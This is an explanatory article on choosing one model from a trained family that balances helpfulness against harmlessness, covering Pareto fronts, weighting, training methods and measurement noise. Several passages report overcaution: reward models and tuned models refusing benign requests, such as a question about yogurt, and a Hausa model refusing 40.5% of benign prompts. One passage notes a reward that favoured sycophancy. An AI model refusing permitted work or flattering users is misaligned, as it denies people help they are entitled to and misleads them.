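# Choosing one model from a trained family that trades off alignment objectives

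## The choice that remains after training

Companies train AI assistants for several qualities at once. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often focuses on two of these, helpfulness (answering what users ask) and harmlessness (declining requests whose answers would hurt someone). An *objective* is a quality that developers train and score a model on.

Several training methods produce a *tradeoff family*, which is a set of language models, or one model with an adjustable setting, whose members balance the same objectives differently. One member may answer nearly every innocent request but also a fair number of dangerous ones, while another may refuse almost all dangerous requests but also many innocent ones. The member chosen for use is the *operating point*, and the person or body whose preferences ought to settle the choice is the *decision-maker*.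 Engineers and water managers faced similar choices long before language models, and many of the tools for making them come from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the field that studies choices among options scored on several objectives.

### Why the objectives conflict

Dangerous and innocent requests can look much the same. Someone who asks how to pick a lock may be a burglar or may have lost a key. A model that cannot distinguish the two has to treat them alike. If developers train it to refuse such requests more often, its harmlessness score rises because it refuses more dangerous ones, but its helpfulness score falls because it also refuses more innocent ones. Training it to refuse less often has the opposite effect.

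In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Llama 3 with a harmless-response rate of 46.7%. Further training on safety data alone raised that rate to 90.4% but lowered the model's win rate in helpfulness comparisons from 50% to 35.9%. Training on helpfulness data alone raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the harmless-response rate to 30.0%.

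The conflict also appears in reward models, which score responses in place of human judges during training. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 of them on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. They tested the harmlessness-only models on prompts that were dangerous or only sounded dangerous. These models scored refusal higher in 98.7% of the cases where refusal was right, but scored the answer higher in only 5.8% of the cases where answering was right. They had learned to favour refusal more than to recognise danger. Models trained on both kinds of data reproduced only 62% of the correct judgments made by at least one of the models trained on only one kind on harmlessness tasks, and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This is a strict comparison because the models trained on only one kind tend to be right about opposite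 cases.

The neuron-level result is harder to dismiss. Nearly half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova linked to either objective were linked to both. Copying those neurons' activity from one specialist into a mixed model shifted its judgments in one direction, and copying it from the other specialist shifted them in the opposite direction. The models were all small ones from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the pattern may be weaker in larger models.

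Some of the conflict between objectives is avoidable. Huang and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the training prompts. A prompt that contains only a dangerous request leaves little room for a helpful answer, and sampling 64 answers instead of 16 did not produce better ones. Their method rewrites such prompts to include a second, complementary need, which raised the average reward by 4.6% when they trained for both objectives together. Better training can therefore improve a model on both objectives, but a choice remains. Even without the rewriting, one of their models, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, reached 99.5% harmless responses and a 54.4% win rate. Both figures are better than the starting model's, but the win rate is well below the 68.3% achieved by training for helpfulness alone.

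### Dominance and the Pareto front

"Beats on both counts" has an exact form. Write fᵢ(m) for the score of model m on objective i, with higher scores better. Model y *dominates* model x when

fᵢ(y) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every objective i, and fⱼ(y) > fⱼ(x) for at least one objective j.

The models that no other model dominates make up the *Pareto front*. Moving from one point on the front to another always means doing worse on at least one objective. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) write in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* that the front has no single, objectively best member, and that researchers in the field assume a decision-maker who chooses by subjective preference.

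Published test results show how far dominance can narrow the choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a test of coding assistants on 61 malicious requests, which a model should refuse, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, which it should help with. Anthropic ran each request ten times.

| Claude model | Malicious requests refused (%) | Permitted requests helped (%) |
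|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 96.2 | 89.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3 | 99.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6 | 97.3 |

Opus 4.8 dominates Sonnet 5, and Mythos 5 dominates Sonnet 4.6. Three models remain, and dominance has nothing further to offer. Nor does it rank Sonnet 5 against its own predecessor: the newer model refuses almost 16 points more of the malicious requests and helps with almost 6 points fewer of the permitted ones. (These are separate products that also differ in ability, not a tradeoff family, but the arithmetic is the same.)

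Scores on several objectives give only a partial order, so some pairs of models can't be ranked as they could be on a single objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that finding the best option takes additional information about how to prioritise the objectives. More training data or a better optimizer does not supply that information.

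### Seven invented models

A small example makes the later methods easier to compare. The numbers are invented: nobody has trained or tested these models.

| Model | Benign requests answered (%) | Harmful requests declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 |
| B | 96 | 78 |
| C | 93 | 88 |
| D | 88 | 93 |
| E | 80 | 96 |
| F | 68 | 98 |
| G | 50 | 99 |

From A down to G, the first score (benign requests answered) falls at every step and the second (harmful requests declined) rises. No model dominates another, so all seven lie on the front. A model scoring (90, 85) would not lie on the front, because C scores higher on both objectives.

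### Weighted sums and normalization

The most familiar way to turn several scores into one is the *weighted sum*. A *weight vector* holds one number for each objective, none of them negative, and the numbers sum to one. For k objectives the total for model m is

U(m) = w₁f₁(m) + w₂f₂(m) + … + wₖfₖ(m).

With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, models C and D tie at 90.5 and the other five score lower. A scores highest when the weight on answering benign requests is above 0.9, and G scores highest when it is below about 0.05. Each of the seven models scores highest for some weights, so people who agree to use a weighted sum still have to choose the weights before they can select a model.

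Choosing by weighted sum can also miss a model that lies on the front. Suppose the family had an extra member at (90, 90). No other member dominates it, yet C or D has a higher total whatever the weights. Hayes and colleagues describe mixing options at random as a way around this gap. Sending half of all conversations to C and half to D would average 90.5 on both objectives, better than the extra model. But random choice is not always acceptable. They give the example of medical treatment, where patients would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random.

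Weights also depend on the units of the scores. The usual remedy starts from two reference values for each objective. The *ideal point* collects the best score on each objective along the front, and the *nadir point* collects the worst. For the seven models the ideal point is (98, 99) and the nadir point is (50, 60). No model reaches the ideal. *Normalization* then rescales every score so that the nadir becomes 0 and the ideal becomes 1:

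nᵢ(m) = (fᵢ(m) − nadirᵢ) / (idealᵢ − nadirᵢ).

For C this gives (93 − 50)/48 = 0.896 on benign requests and (88 − 60)/39 = 0.718 on harmful ones. For D it gives (88 − 50)/48 = 0.792 and (93 − 60)/39 = 0.846.

After rescaling, equal weights no longer produce a tie, even though the models are unchanged. C totals 0.807 and D totals 0.819. Each percentage point of harmful requests declined now adds 1/39 to the score for that objective, while each point of benign requests answered adds only 1/48 to its own, so the rescaling has shifted weight toward declining harmful requests.

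Some rescaling is hard to avoid when one objective is a percentage and another is, for example, a cost in dollars, and *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) found normalization crucial where ranges differ. But the most extreme members of the family set the ends of the scale. Removing G, which answers only half of the benign requests and which few developers would release, raises the nadir for benign requests to 68 and lowers the ideal for harmful ones to 98. Equal weights then favour C, by 0.785 to 0.768. The same paper proposes cutting off the very steep and very flat ends of a front before anyone chooses. That step would change the answer in this example, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the weights.

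### What training leaves open

Newer training methods handle conflicting objectives better, but people still have to choose the numbers that set the trade-off. The method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) resolves conflicts between the objectives' training signals and provably reaches Pareto-critical points, where no small change to the model improves every objective at once, but the user specifies how much weight each objective gets. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) instead maximizes one objective while keeping the others above thresholds that someone has to set. It does this because helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization", meaning no obvious formula combines them into one number.

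A developer can still adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness after training a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares models with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company supplies on claude.ai. For Fable 5.1, the prompt raised the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, and refusals of benign requests from zero to 0.34%. Both rates also rose for the other three models tested both ways. On those figures, the prompt seems worth the few extra refusals. The choice was harder for the filters that block risky cybersecurity requests, where Anthropic opted for "a wider safety margin" and accepted that the filters would stop some benign uses. It also released the same trained weights in two configurations, with stricter safeguards for the public and looser ones in certain domains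 for vetted users.

### Before, after or during the search

Methods differ in when the decision-maker states preferences. In an *a priori* method, the decision-maker fixes the weights or targets first, and developers train one model to match them. In an *a posteriori* method, developers map the Pareto front first, and the decision-maker then picks a point on it. *Interactive* methods, as *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) describes them, generate points on the front in rounds and incorporate more of the decision-maker's preferences as they go.

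Hayes and colleagues make the fullest case against committing to a formula at the start. Their first objection is that engineers have to guess at a weighting and adjust it until the model's behaviour seems acceptable, and they may never find a much better option. Outcomes also need not change in proportion to the weights. On the raw scores for the seven models, C wins at every weight on benign requests from 0.55 to 0.75. Raising the weight to 0.80 switches the choice to B, whose refusal rate on harmful requests is ten points lower, a change few people could foresee from the weights alone.

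They also object that an engineer who sets the weights is assuming what the real decision-maker wants, whether that is a government or a company's board. They think engineers should not carry that responsibility in important matters. A single combined score also makes later disputes hard to resolve, because it hides which objective suffered. If people change their minds, a developer who has the whole front can switch to another member without training again.

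A practical example comes from two studies of a mechanical clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined the two aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of valuing them and found better controllers than the first.

Stating preferences without knowing what is achievable can also misdirect the search. *Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared search algorithms that aim for a decision-maker's target scores with algorithms that ignore preferences and spread their solutions along the front. In an investment problem with three objectives, the first targets were too ambitious for any portfolio to meet, and the guided algorithms found much the same solutions as the unguided ones. When the targets were made more realistic, two of the three guided algorithms came much closer to them. The investor was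 hypothetical and the researchers chose each revision, so the experiment shows that correcting targets can help but doesn't test whether people correct them well.

Waiting until after training to choose also has drawbacks. Li and colleagues point out that the number of points needed to represent a front grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and that people struggle to understand a front with many dimensions. In their experiments, the unguided algorithms were competitive mainly when there were few objectives. This favours looking at the front first when the only objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, but the case is much weaker with ten. Hayes and colleagues consider it appropriate to train for a single solution when the decision-maker's preferences are known and unlikely to change.

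Once the front is visible, the decision-maker can choose a model using an explicit formula or pick one without stating reasons. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys aids for this stage, including charts and methods for finding patterns in the set of solutions and exploring uncertainty. Seven models fit in a short table, but an adjustable model may have hundreds of distinct settings, in which case somebody has to select a few to show.

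Boehmer and Wittmann compare several rules for making that selection and find that the choice of rule has a decisive effect on which options are kept. One common rule chooses options that are as far apart as possible, and another ensures that every omitted option is close to one that is shown. If distance is the sum of the differences in the two raw scores, the first rule picks A, D and G from the seven invented models, and the second picks A, C and F. Either rule leaves out one of the two models that tie for first place at equal weights, so the decision-maker never sees it.

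## How a tradeoff family is built and measured

The seven invented models have exact scores and required no training. Real families are trained with methods that differ in what the user sets, the resources each extra model requires, and how closely the models' behaviour follows the setting.

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers to prompts, a reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because optimizing the score too hard often makes the model worse in other ways. With several objectives, developers usually train or reuse one reward model for each and combine the scores with a weight vector.

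### One training run for each weight vector

The most direct method fixes the weights w₁ … wₖ and then trains a model π to maximize

average of [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here rᵢ(x, y) is the i-th reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀. Each new weight vector requires another training run and another stored model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) varied the weights on two objectives in steps of 0.1, which took eleven runs and 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor (GPU).

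The weights guarantee at most the best total for that formula, not any particular balance of behaviour. As the seven invented models showed, changing the weights need not produce a matching change in the result.

Developers can use less computing for each run. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting fronts matched or beat those of existing methods with a third of the computing that multi-objective RLHF needed. However, the method still trains a separate model for each weight vector.

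*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) gave developers many more weights to adjust. The researchers used a Claude model to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its assistant should behave, into 329 grading criteria, such as whether an answer facilitates harm or overstates certainty. They used 89 of these in their experiments. A language model grades each candidate answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. The researchers set the starting weights by fitting a linear model to AI rankings of the answers. To make another member of the family, a developer changes a weight, picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed pool and fine-tunes the model on those answers.

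In three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters, raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful and more harmful, even for categories of harm that the researchers had left out of training. The choice of prompts partly guaranteed this result, because the researchers kept only those for which the more helpful of two existing answers was also the less safe. The tradeoff on everyday requests could be much milder. Raising the weight also moved some models' political answers in a liberal direction, most clearly for Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. Scores for knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, though some fell below those of the untuned models.

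### Combining specialists

A developer can avoid most of these runs by training one specialist per objective and combining the specialists afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, did this by averaging the models' parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. All the specialists start from the same pretrained model. If θ₁ holds the parameters of the helpfulness specialist and θ₂ those of the harmlessness specialist, the combined model is

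θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1.

The user sets λ after training, and the result takes no more compute to run than a single model. The method depends on what Rame and colleagues call linear mode connectivity, which means that on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as well as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores. An equal blend of two specialists, for example, must score at least as high as the midpoint of their scores. The property tends to hold when the specialists have stayed close to a common starting model, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

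Their main language experiments used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They compared fronts by the area between each front and an optimal point, so smaller is better. Averaging two specialists, which takes two training runs, gave nearly the same front as separate runs at many weights. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, averaging was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

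Converting a user's weights into averaging coefficients is less dependable than the front itself. Rame and colleagues suggest using the weights directly as coefficients or choosing the coefficients on validation data. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that under the usual KL penalty, the best model for a given weight vector may not be any average of the specialists. Even when an average is best, its coefficients can differ from the weights. Experiments with three objectives support this. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that most averages of helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness specialists clustered in one corner of the score space, even though the weights were spread evenly across their whole range.

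Parameter averaging also works between a safety-trained model and a version of it fine-tuned for another task. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use. Ordinary fine-tuning had made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Averaging reduced compliance, often to near its original level, and kept most of the gain on the new task. Varying the averaging coefficient traced a smooth front between safety and task performance, and the researchers picked a value by performance on validation data.

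Shi and colleagues combine the specialists' predictions instead of their parameters, which they call multi-objective decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every specialist gives a probability to each possible next token s, and the method chooses the token with the largest value of

π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂ × … × πₖ(s)^wₖ.

Suppose the helpfulness specialist gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the harmlessness specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At equal weights, "Sorry" scores higher, by 0.42 to 0.28. "Sure" scores higher only when the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.61, because the harmlessness specialist gives its top word a higher probability than the helpfulness specialist does. So equal weights do not guarantee the specialists equal influence over each word.

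The specialists must share a token vocabulary but can differ in size. The user can change the weights for every conversation, but the developer has to keep all the specialists in memory and run them all for every token. At equal weights on three objectives, the overall reward was 12.8% higher than with parameter averaging. Separate training was still better at balancing harmlessness against humour.

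Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that developers need to test the weights they choose. The experiment mixed a coding model, a safety-tuned model and a general assistant. With weights of about a third each, the mixture scored 21.95 on a coding test, lower than any of the three alone (41.68, 26.2 and 27.4), but it beat all three on one of the reasoning tests. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.12 on the coding test, higher than the coding model alone. The formula also accepts negative weights, and a negative weight on harmlessness made answers much more harmful, so a developer who lets users set the weights would have to limit their range.

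### One model that takes the setting as input

The remaining constructions train a single model to behave differently at different settings. Panacea puts the user's objective weights into the network. Zhong and colleagues freeze the original parameters and add a small trainable adjustment to each layer, written as a product of three matrices. The middle matrix is diagonal, and its entries (singular values) control how strongly each part of the adjustment acts. Eight entries hold what the objectives have in common. The others are the user's weights, multiplied by a scale factor learned for each matrix. During training, every batch comes with a random weight vector, and the model learns to maximize the total of the objectives weighted by that vector.

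Zhong and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole front if the model can reach the best total for every weight vector and can represent every distribution of answers. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy. Lee and colleagues treat a related condition as an idealization for any single network, which is more plausible. Experimental results are also mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea beat both parameter averaging and eleven separately trained models. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea in their training setup, it produced a worse front than parameter averaging for the same two objectives.

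Other methods put the setting in the prompt. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model on answers labelled with their scores, so that the prompt can state a target score for each objective. This needs no reinforcement learning, and Yang, Pan and colleagues report that it takes about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective RLHF. In Lee and colleagues' timings, the figure is nearer 20%.

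The user sets target scores, so someone who thinks in weights must convert them. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, object to the conversion that Rewards-in-Context uses. With two objectives, it sets the target for any objective weighted above one half to the highest score found in the data, and varies only the target for the less important objective. Weights of 0.6 and 0.9 on helpfulness therefore produce the same helpfulness target. High targets for both objectives also may not be achievable together.

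MO-ODPO, as Lee and colleagues describe it, puts the weights in the prompt. The model writes two answers, and DPO trains it to favour the one with the higher weighted reward. Training uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. If the starting model's answers hardly differ along the objectives, changing the weights rarely changes the winner, and the model learns to ignore the weights. This may be why the front stayed bunched together when Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the method by training small adjustments to a 7-billion-parameter model. MO-ODPO's developers had reported a well-spread front after training all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

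### MAESTRO

Panacea and MO-ODPO draw their training weights from a distribution that the developer fixes in advance. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour against helpfulness, and drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, released in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training.

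The prompt begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The current model answers a small batch of prompts under randomly drawn weights. The algorithm shifts the distribution toward weights for which the weighted score is low. For this step it replaces raw rewards with approximate ranks within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers does not dominate.
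2. The algorithm draws new weights from the shifted distribution, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise its weighted reward under them.

This concentrates training on the settings where the model scores worst. The algorithm does not distinguish low-scoring settings where the model could improve from those where no model could do much better.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on BeaverTails, a set of mostly dangerous prompts, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They measured each front by its *hypervolume*. For two objectives, this is the area, bounded by a fixed lower corner, of score combinations that at least one member of the family matches or beats. The table gives averages over five training runs for harmlessness against helpfulness. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its specialists on uneven mixtures of the objectives.

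| Method | What the user sets | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Weights, before training | 101.94 | not in the five-run comparison |
| Rewarded Soups | Averaging coefficients | 18.53 | 8.79 |
| Bone Soups | Weights, converted to coefficients | at least 18.78 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 20.12 | 6.60 |
| Panacea | Weights inside the network | 20.37 | 7.72 |
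| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 8.95 | 10.59 |

MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups is several times the variation between runs. At each method's worst setting, the weighted reward was 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.41 for Bone Soups, the next best method. The whole family took no longer to train than one of the eleven separate runs in the old approach, which took about 9.3 hours.

Lee and colleagues' plots also show MAESTRO matching or beating the separately trained models. In principle, no shared model can beat a model trained for one weight vector at those weights, so where MAESTRO wins, the separate runs probably didn't reach the best possible result. Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern with Panacea and suggest that training on one objective had helped with the other.

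The advantage nearly disappeared on summaries, where the objectives were overall quality and faithfulness to the source. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478 and Bone Soups' was 1.470, a difference well within the variation between runs. Many of MAESTRO's settings were dominated by others, so a user who changed the setting could get a summary that was worse on both objectives. With a different reward model for quality, all settings gave nearly the same responses. There was little tradeoff to control because these two objectives conflict much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

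Even where MAESTRO works well, "80% harmless" is a weight in a training formula, not a measurement of the model's behaviour. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some with all the weight on helpfulness, added a reminder about licences at equal weights, and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. A developer would have to test each setting and report how the model behaved before a decision-maker could choose sensibly.

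Some multi-objective methods produce one model instead of a family, and nobody chooses how that model balances the objectives. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) calculate new weights at every training step, looking for an update that improves all the objectives together. Training ends near a point where no small change helps every objective.

### Points that a weighted sum cannot reach

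Most of these methods train on a weighted sum, which limits the points they can find. On a plot of two scores, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Maximizing the total means sliding this line outward until it touches the last available point. If the front bulges outward everywhere (a concave front), each point on it is the last one touched for some slope. If part of the front bends inward, the last point touched is always outside the dent, whatever the slope. Lee and colleagues call the reachable points *supported*. The extra model at (90, 90) in the earlier example was unsupported.

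In theory, any dent in the tradeoff curve would disappear if developers could use every possible distribution of answers, including random mixtures of two models' behaviour. But a real network with one set of parameters can't necessarily imitate such a mixture.

Other training formulas can find models in a dent. Zhong and colleagues also trained Panacea with the Chebyshev rule, which multiplies each score's shortfall from an ideal by that objective's weight and minimizes the largest result. With equal weights and the ideal point (98, 99), the model at (90, 90) has a largest shortfall of 9 points, against 11 for C and 10 for D, so this rule selects the model that no weighted sum can. In their experiments, the Chebyshev fronts had slightly smaller hypervolumes than the weighted-sum fronts, so there was no sign of a large dent. Gu and colleagues represent a preference as a direction in the space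 of scores and fine-tune on the best answers whose scores lie near that direction. Another option is to hold one objective above a threshold during training, as in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*.

### Whether the scores stand for the objectives

Nearly all these fronts show scores from reward models rather than human judgments. Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing answers with reward models that had played no part in training. MAESTRO still scored best, but the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed because the method had learned to fit particular reward models more than the objectives behind them.

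The same check revealed a fault in one of the reward models used in training. At settings that favoured harmlessness, models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, while the new one penalised them. This fits Tanwar and Atanasova's finding that reward models trained only on harmlessness data scored refusals above other responses almost regardless of the question. A decision-maker using the original scores would have mistaken needless refusals for extra safety. Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because refusing is usually correct there, but that also makes it a poor test for needless refusals.

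Other automatic scorers have limitations too. Farn and colleagues used a classifier that labels answers harmful or safe, and they warn that it can misjudge subtle requests. It also doesn't measure severity. Two models that each comply with 4% of harmful requests could pose very different risks if one writes insults and the other gives instructions for a weapon.

Grading many behaviours separately makes some errors easier to find. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to Gemma's rankings, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. They could see and reverse this mistake, which a single overall reward would have hidden. But errors in the individual grades remained, so a sycophantic answer wrongly given a low sycophancy grade could still win even when sycophancy was heavily penalised.

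Reward scores are a weak basis for choosing an operating point. The rates at which a model answers benign requests and declines harmful ones are easier to interpret. These rates are more credible when they come from a scorer that wasn't used in training and people check a sample of its verdicts. Hypervolume is of little use at this stage because it rates a whole family, and the decision-maker will use only one member.

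### Noise and the luckiest candidate

Even a perfect scorer sees only a limited number of prompts. Suppose that a developer tests the seven models on harmful requests, with a separate random sample of 500 for each model. If two models decline fractions p₁ and p₂ of their n prompts, the 95% margin on the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

D declines 93% of harmful requests and E declines 96%, a 3-point gap that barely exceeds the margin of error of about 2.8 points. The gap between E and F is 2 points, within the margin of about 2.1, so F may be no safer than E. But F's answer rate on benign requests is 12 points lower than E's, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

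Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts, and repeating the same prompts is not a substitute for adding new ones. Anthropic's ten attempts at each of 61 malicious requests average out some of the randomness in each model's answers, but they cover no more kinds of request than one attempt at each would.

Giving both models the same prompts helps more. Suppose E wrongly answers 20 of the 500 harmful requests and F wrongly answers 10, with 8 requests in common. E alone fails on 12 prompts and F alone on 2. The gap is still 2 points, but the margin shrinks to about 1.5. If the models were equally safe, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 1% under an exact test. Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Neighbouring members of a family probably do, since they share a starting model and much of their training.

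Noise can also change the apparent shape of a front. The straight line from D to F passes through (80, 95), and E lies at (80, 96). If E's measured refusal rate were just over one point too low, E would appear to fall below that line, and no weighted sum would select it. An error of that size is common with 500 prompts.

When developers test many candidates and keep the best, the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates and the noise in each score. Suppose an adjustable model has 20 settings that all decline exactly 93% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each on its own 500 prompts. The highest of the 20 results will average about 95%, but the setting that produced it will do no better than the others in use.

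Extra members of a tradeoff family take almost no compute to create, so it is easy to score many and pick the best. Rame and colleagues sample many averaging coefficients and keep the one with the highest reward on validation data. This is a reasonable way to choose a coefficient, but the winning score is too high to report as the model's performance, because picking the highest score favors models that got lucky on the validation data. A measured front has the same bias. Models with lucky scores appear on it, while models with unlucky scores seem dominated and drop out, so on average it looks better than the true front.

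To correct the estimate, the developer chooses a setting on one set of prompts and then measures it once on prompts that had no influence on the choice. If the result is disappointing and the developer picks another setting, they need new prompts to measure it. Lee and colleagues used separate prompts for tuning the methods they reimplemented and for the final comparison. They also left out one step of Bone Soups because its released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set.

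Variation between training runs is a separate source of error. A larger test set can show how one trained model behaves, but not whether the method would produce a similar model next time. Lee and colleagues' five runs help answer that second question, but a developer who will deploy one particular model still has to test that model.

### What an average hides

An overall score can hide the fact that a model serves one group of users badly. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Hausa, which more than 200 million people speak. The model refused all 500 harmful prompts, but mainly because it could hardly use the language. Another language model, acting as judge, rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the Hausa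 prompt at all. On benign prompts, it scored only 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness.

They then trained four more versions, which also refused all 500 harmful prompts, so the refusal rate on those prompts could not help in choosing among them. The versions differed considerably on other measures, and none was best on every measure. One wrongly refused 40.5% of benign prompts. Adding more training data, without human correction, reduced this to 24.5% and made refusals more fluent. DPO training reduced it to 11%, but about 95% of that version's refusals of harmful prompts were again of low quality.

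An average over a mixed test can hide a result like this. In a hypothetical test with 900 benign prompts in English and 100 in Hausa, a model that answers 94% of the English prompts well but only 26% of the Hausa ones averages 87%, while a model that answers 85% well in both languages averages 85%. Which model is better depends on who will use it and how much their needs count, but the average weights each language by its number of prompts.

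Scores for separate groups are informative only if each group has enough prompts. If a developer divides 500 harmful prompts equally among ten languages, each language gets 50, and a refusal rate of 93% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That margin is wider than the gap between C and D, so although the full test can just separate D from E, it cannot reliably separate even C from D in any one language.

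## Choosing by the shape of the front: knee points and distance to the ideal

A developer who has measured the front can choose a model from it without asking anyone about preferences, by applying one of several formulas to the scores alone. Most of these formulas select a *knee point*, a point on the front from which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another.

Among the seven invented models, moving from C to B gains 3 points on benign requests answered but loses 10 on harmful requests declined. Moving from D to E gains 3 points on harmful requests declined but loses 8 on benign requests answered. Both look like poor trades. Moving between C and D trades 5 points for 5, so both models are at the corner of the front, and the choice between them depends on the exact definition of a knee.

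*Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* reports that no quantitative definition of a knee point is widely accepted. It also repeats a criticism by the optimization researchers Deb and Gupta that most methods return a point somewhere in the middle of the front, whether or not the tradeoff there is sharp.

### Distance from the line between the extremes

One common rule draws a straight line between the two ends of the normalized front and picks the point farthest from it. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses this rule in engineering, and Li, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility*, trace the idea to a researcher named Das. With two objectives, normalization always puts the ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the distance for a model m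 on the side of the ideal point is

d(m) = (n₁(m) + n₂(m) − 1) / √2.

Only the sum n₁ + n₂ differs between models. It is 1.64 for D and 1.61 for C, so the rule picks D. These sums are twice the equal-weight totals from the earlier normalization example, so the geometric rule is the same as giving each normalized objective a weight of one half.

Chiu, Yen and Juan (2016), in *Minimum Manhattan Distance Approach to Multiple Criteria Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization*, reached the same formula by another route. They compare two options by adding up the gains and losses, each as a percentage of that objective's range, and prefer the option with the positive net gain. They prove that the winner of all such comparisons is the point with the smallest *Manhattan distance* to the ideal point, which is the sum of its shortfalls:

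(1 − n₁(m)) + (1 − n₂(m)) + … + (1 − nₖ(m)).

They also prove that this is a weighted sum of the raw scores in which each objective's weight is one divided by its range. The rule therefore still uses weights, although Chiu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the decision-maker doesn't supply them. For the seven models, the range is 48 points on benign requests and 39 on harmful ones, so anyone who uses the rule accepts an *exchange rate* (the amount of one objective worth giving up for one unit of another) of 48/39, or about 1.23 points on benign requests for each point on harmful ones. This rate follows from how badly the worst model in the family does on each objective, rather than from anyone's choice.

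### Angles

Other rules measure how sharply the front turns. The *reflex angle* at a point is the larger angle between the lines joining it to its two neighbours on the front. This angle is 180 degrees where the front is straight, and the knee is the point where it is largest. With normalized scores, the front turns by 26.1 degrees at D and 25.4 at C, so the rule picks D. With raw percentages, it turns by 24.4 degrees at D and 28.3 at C, so the rule picks C. The distance rule avoids this weakness because stretching one axis moves the line along with the points and leaves their ranking unchanged.

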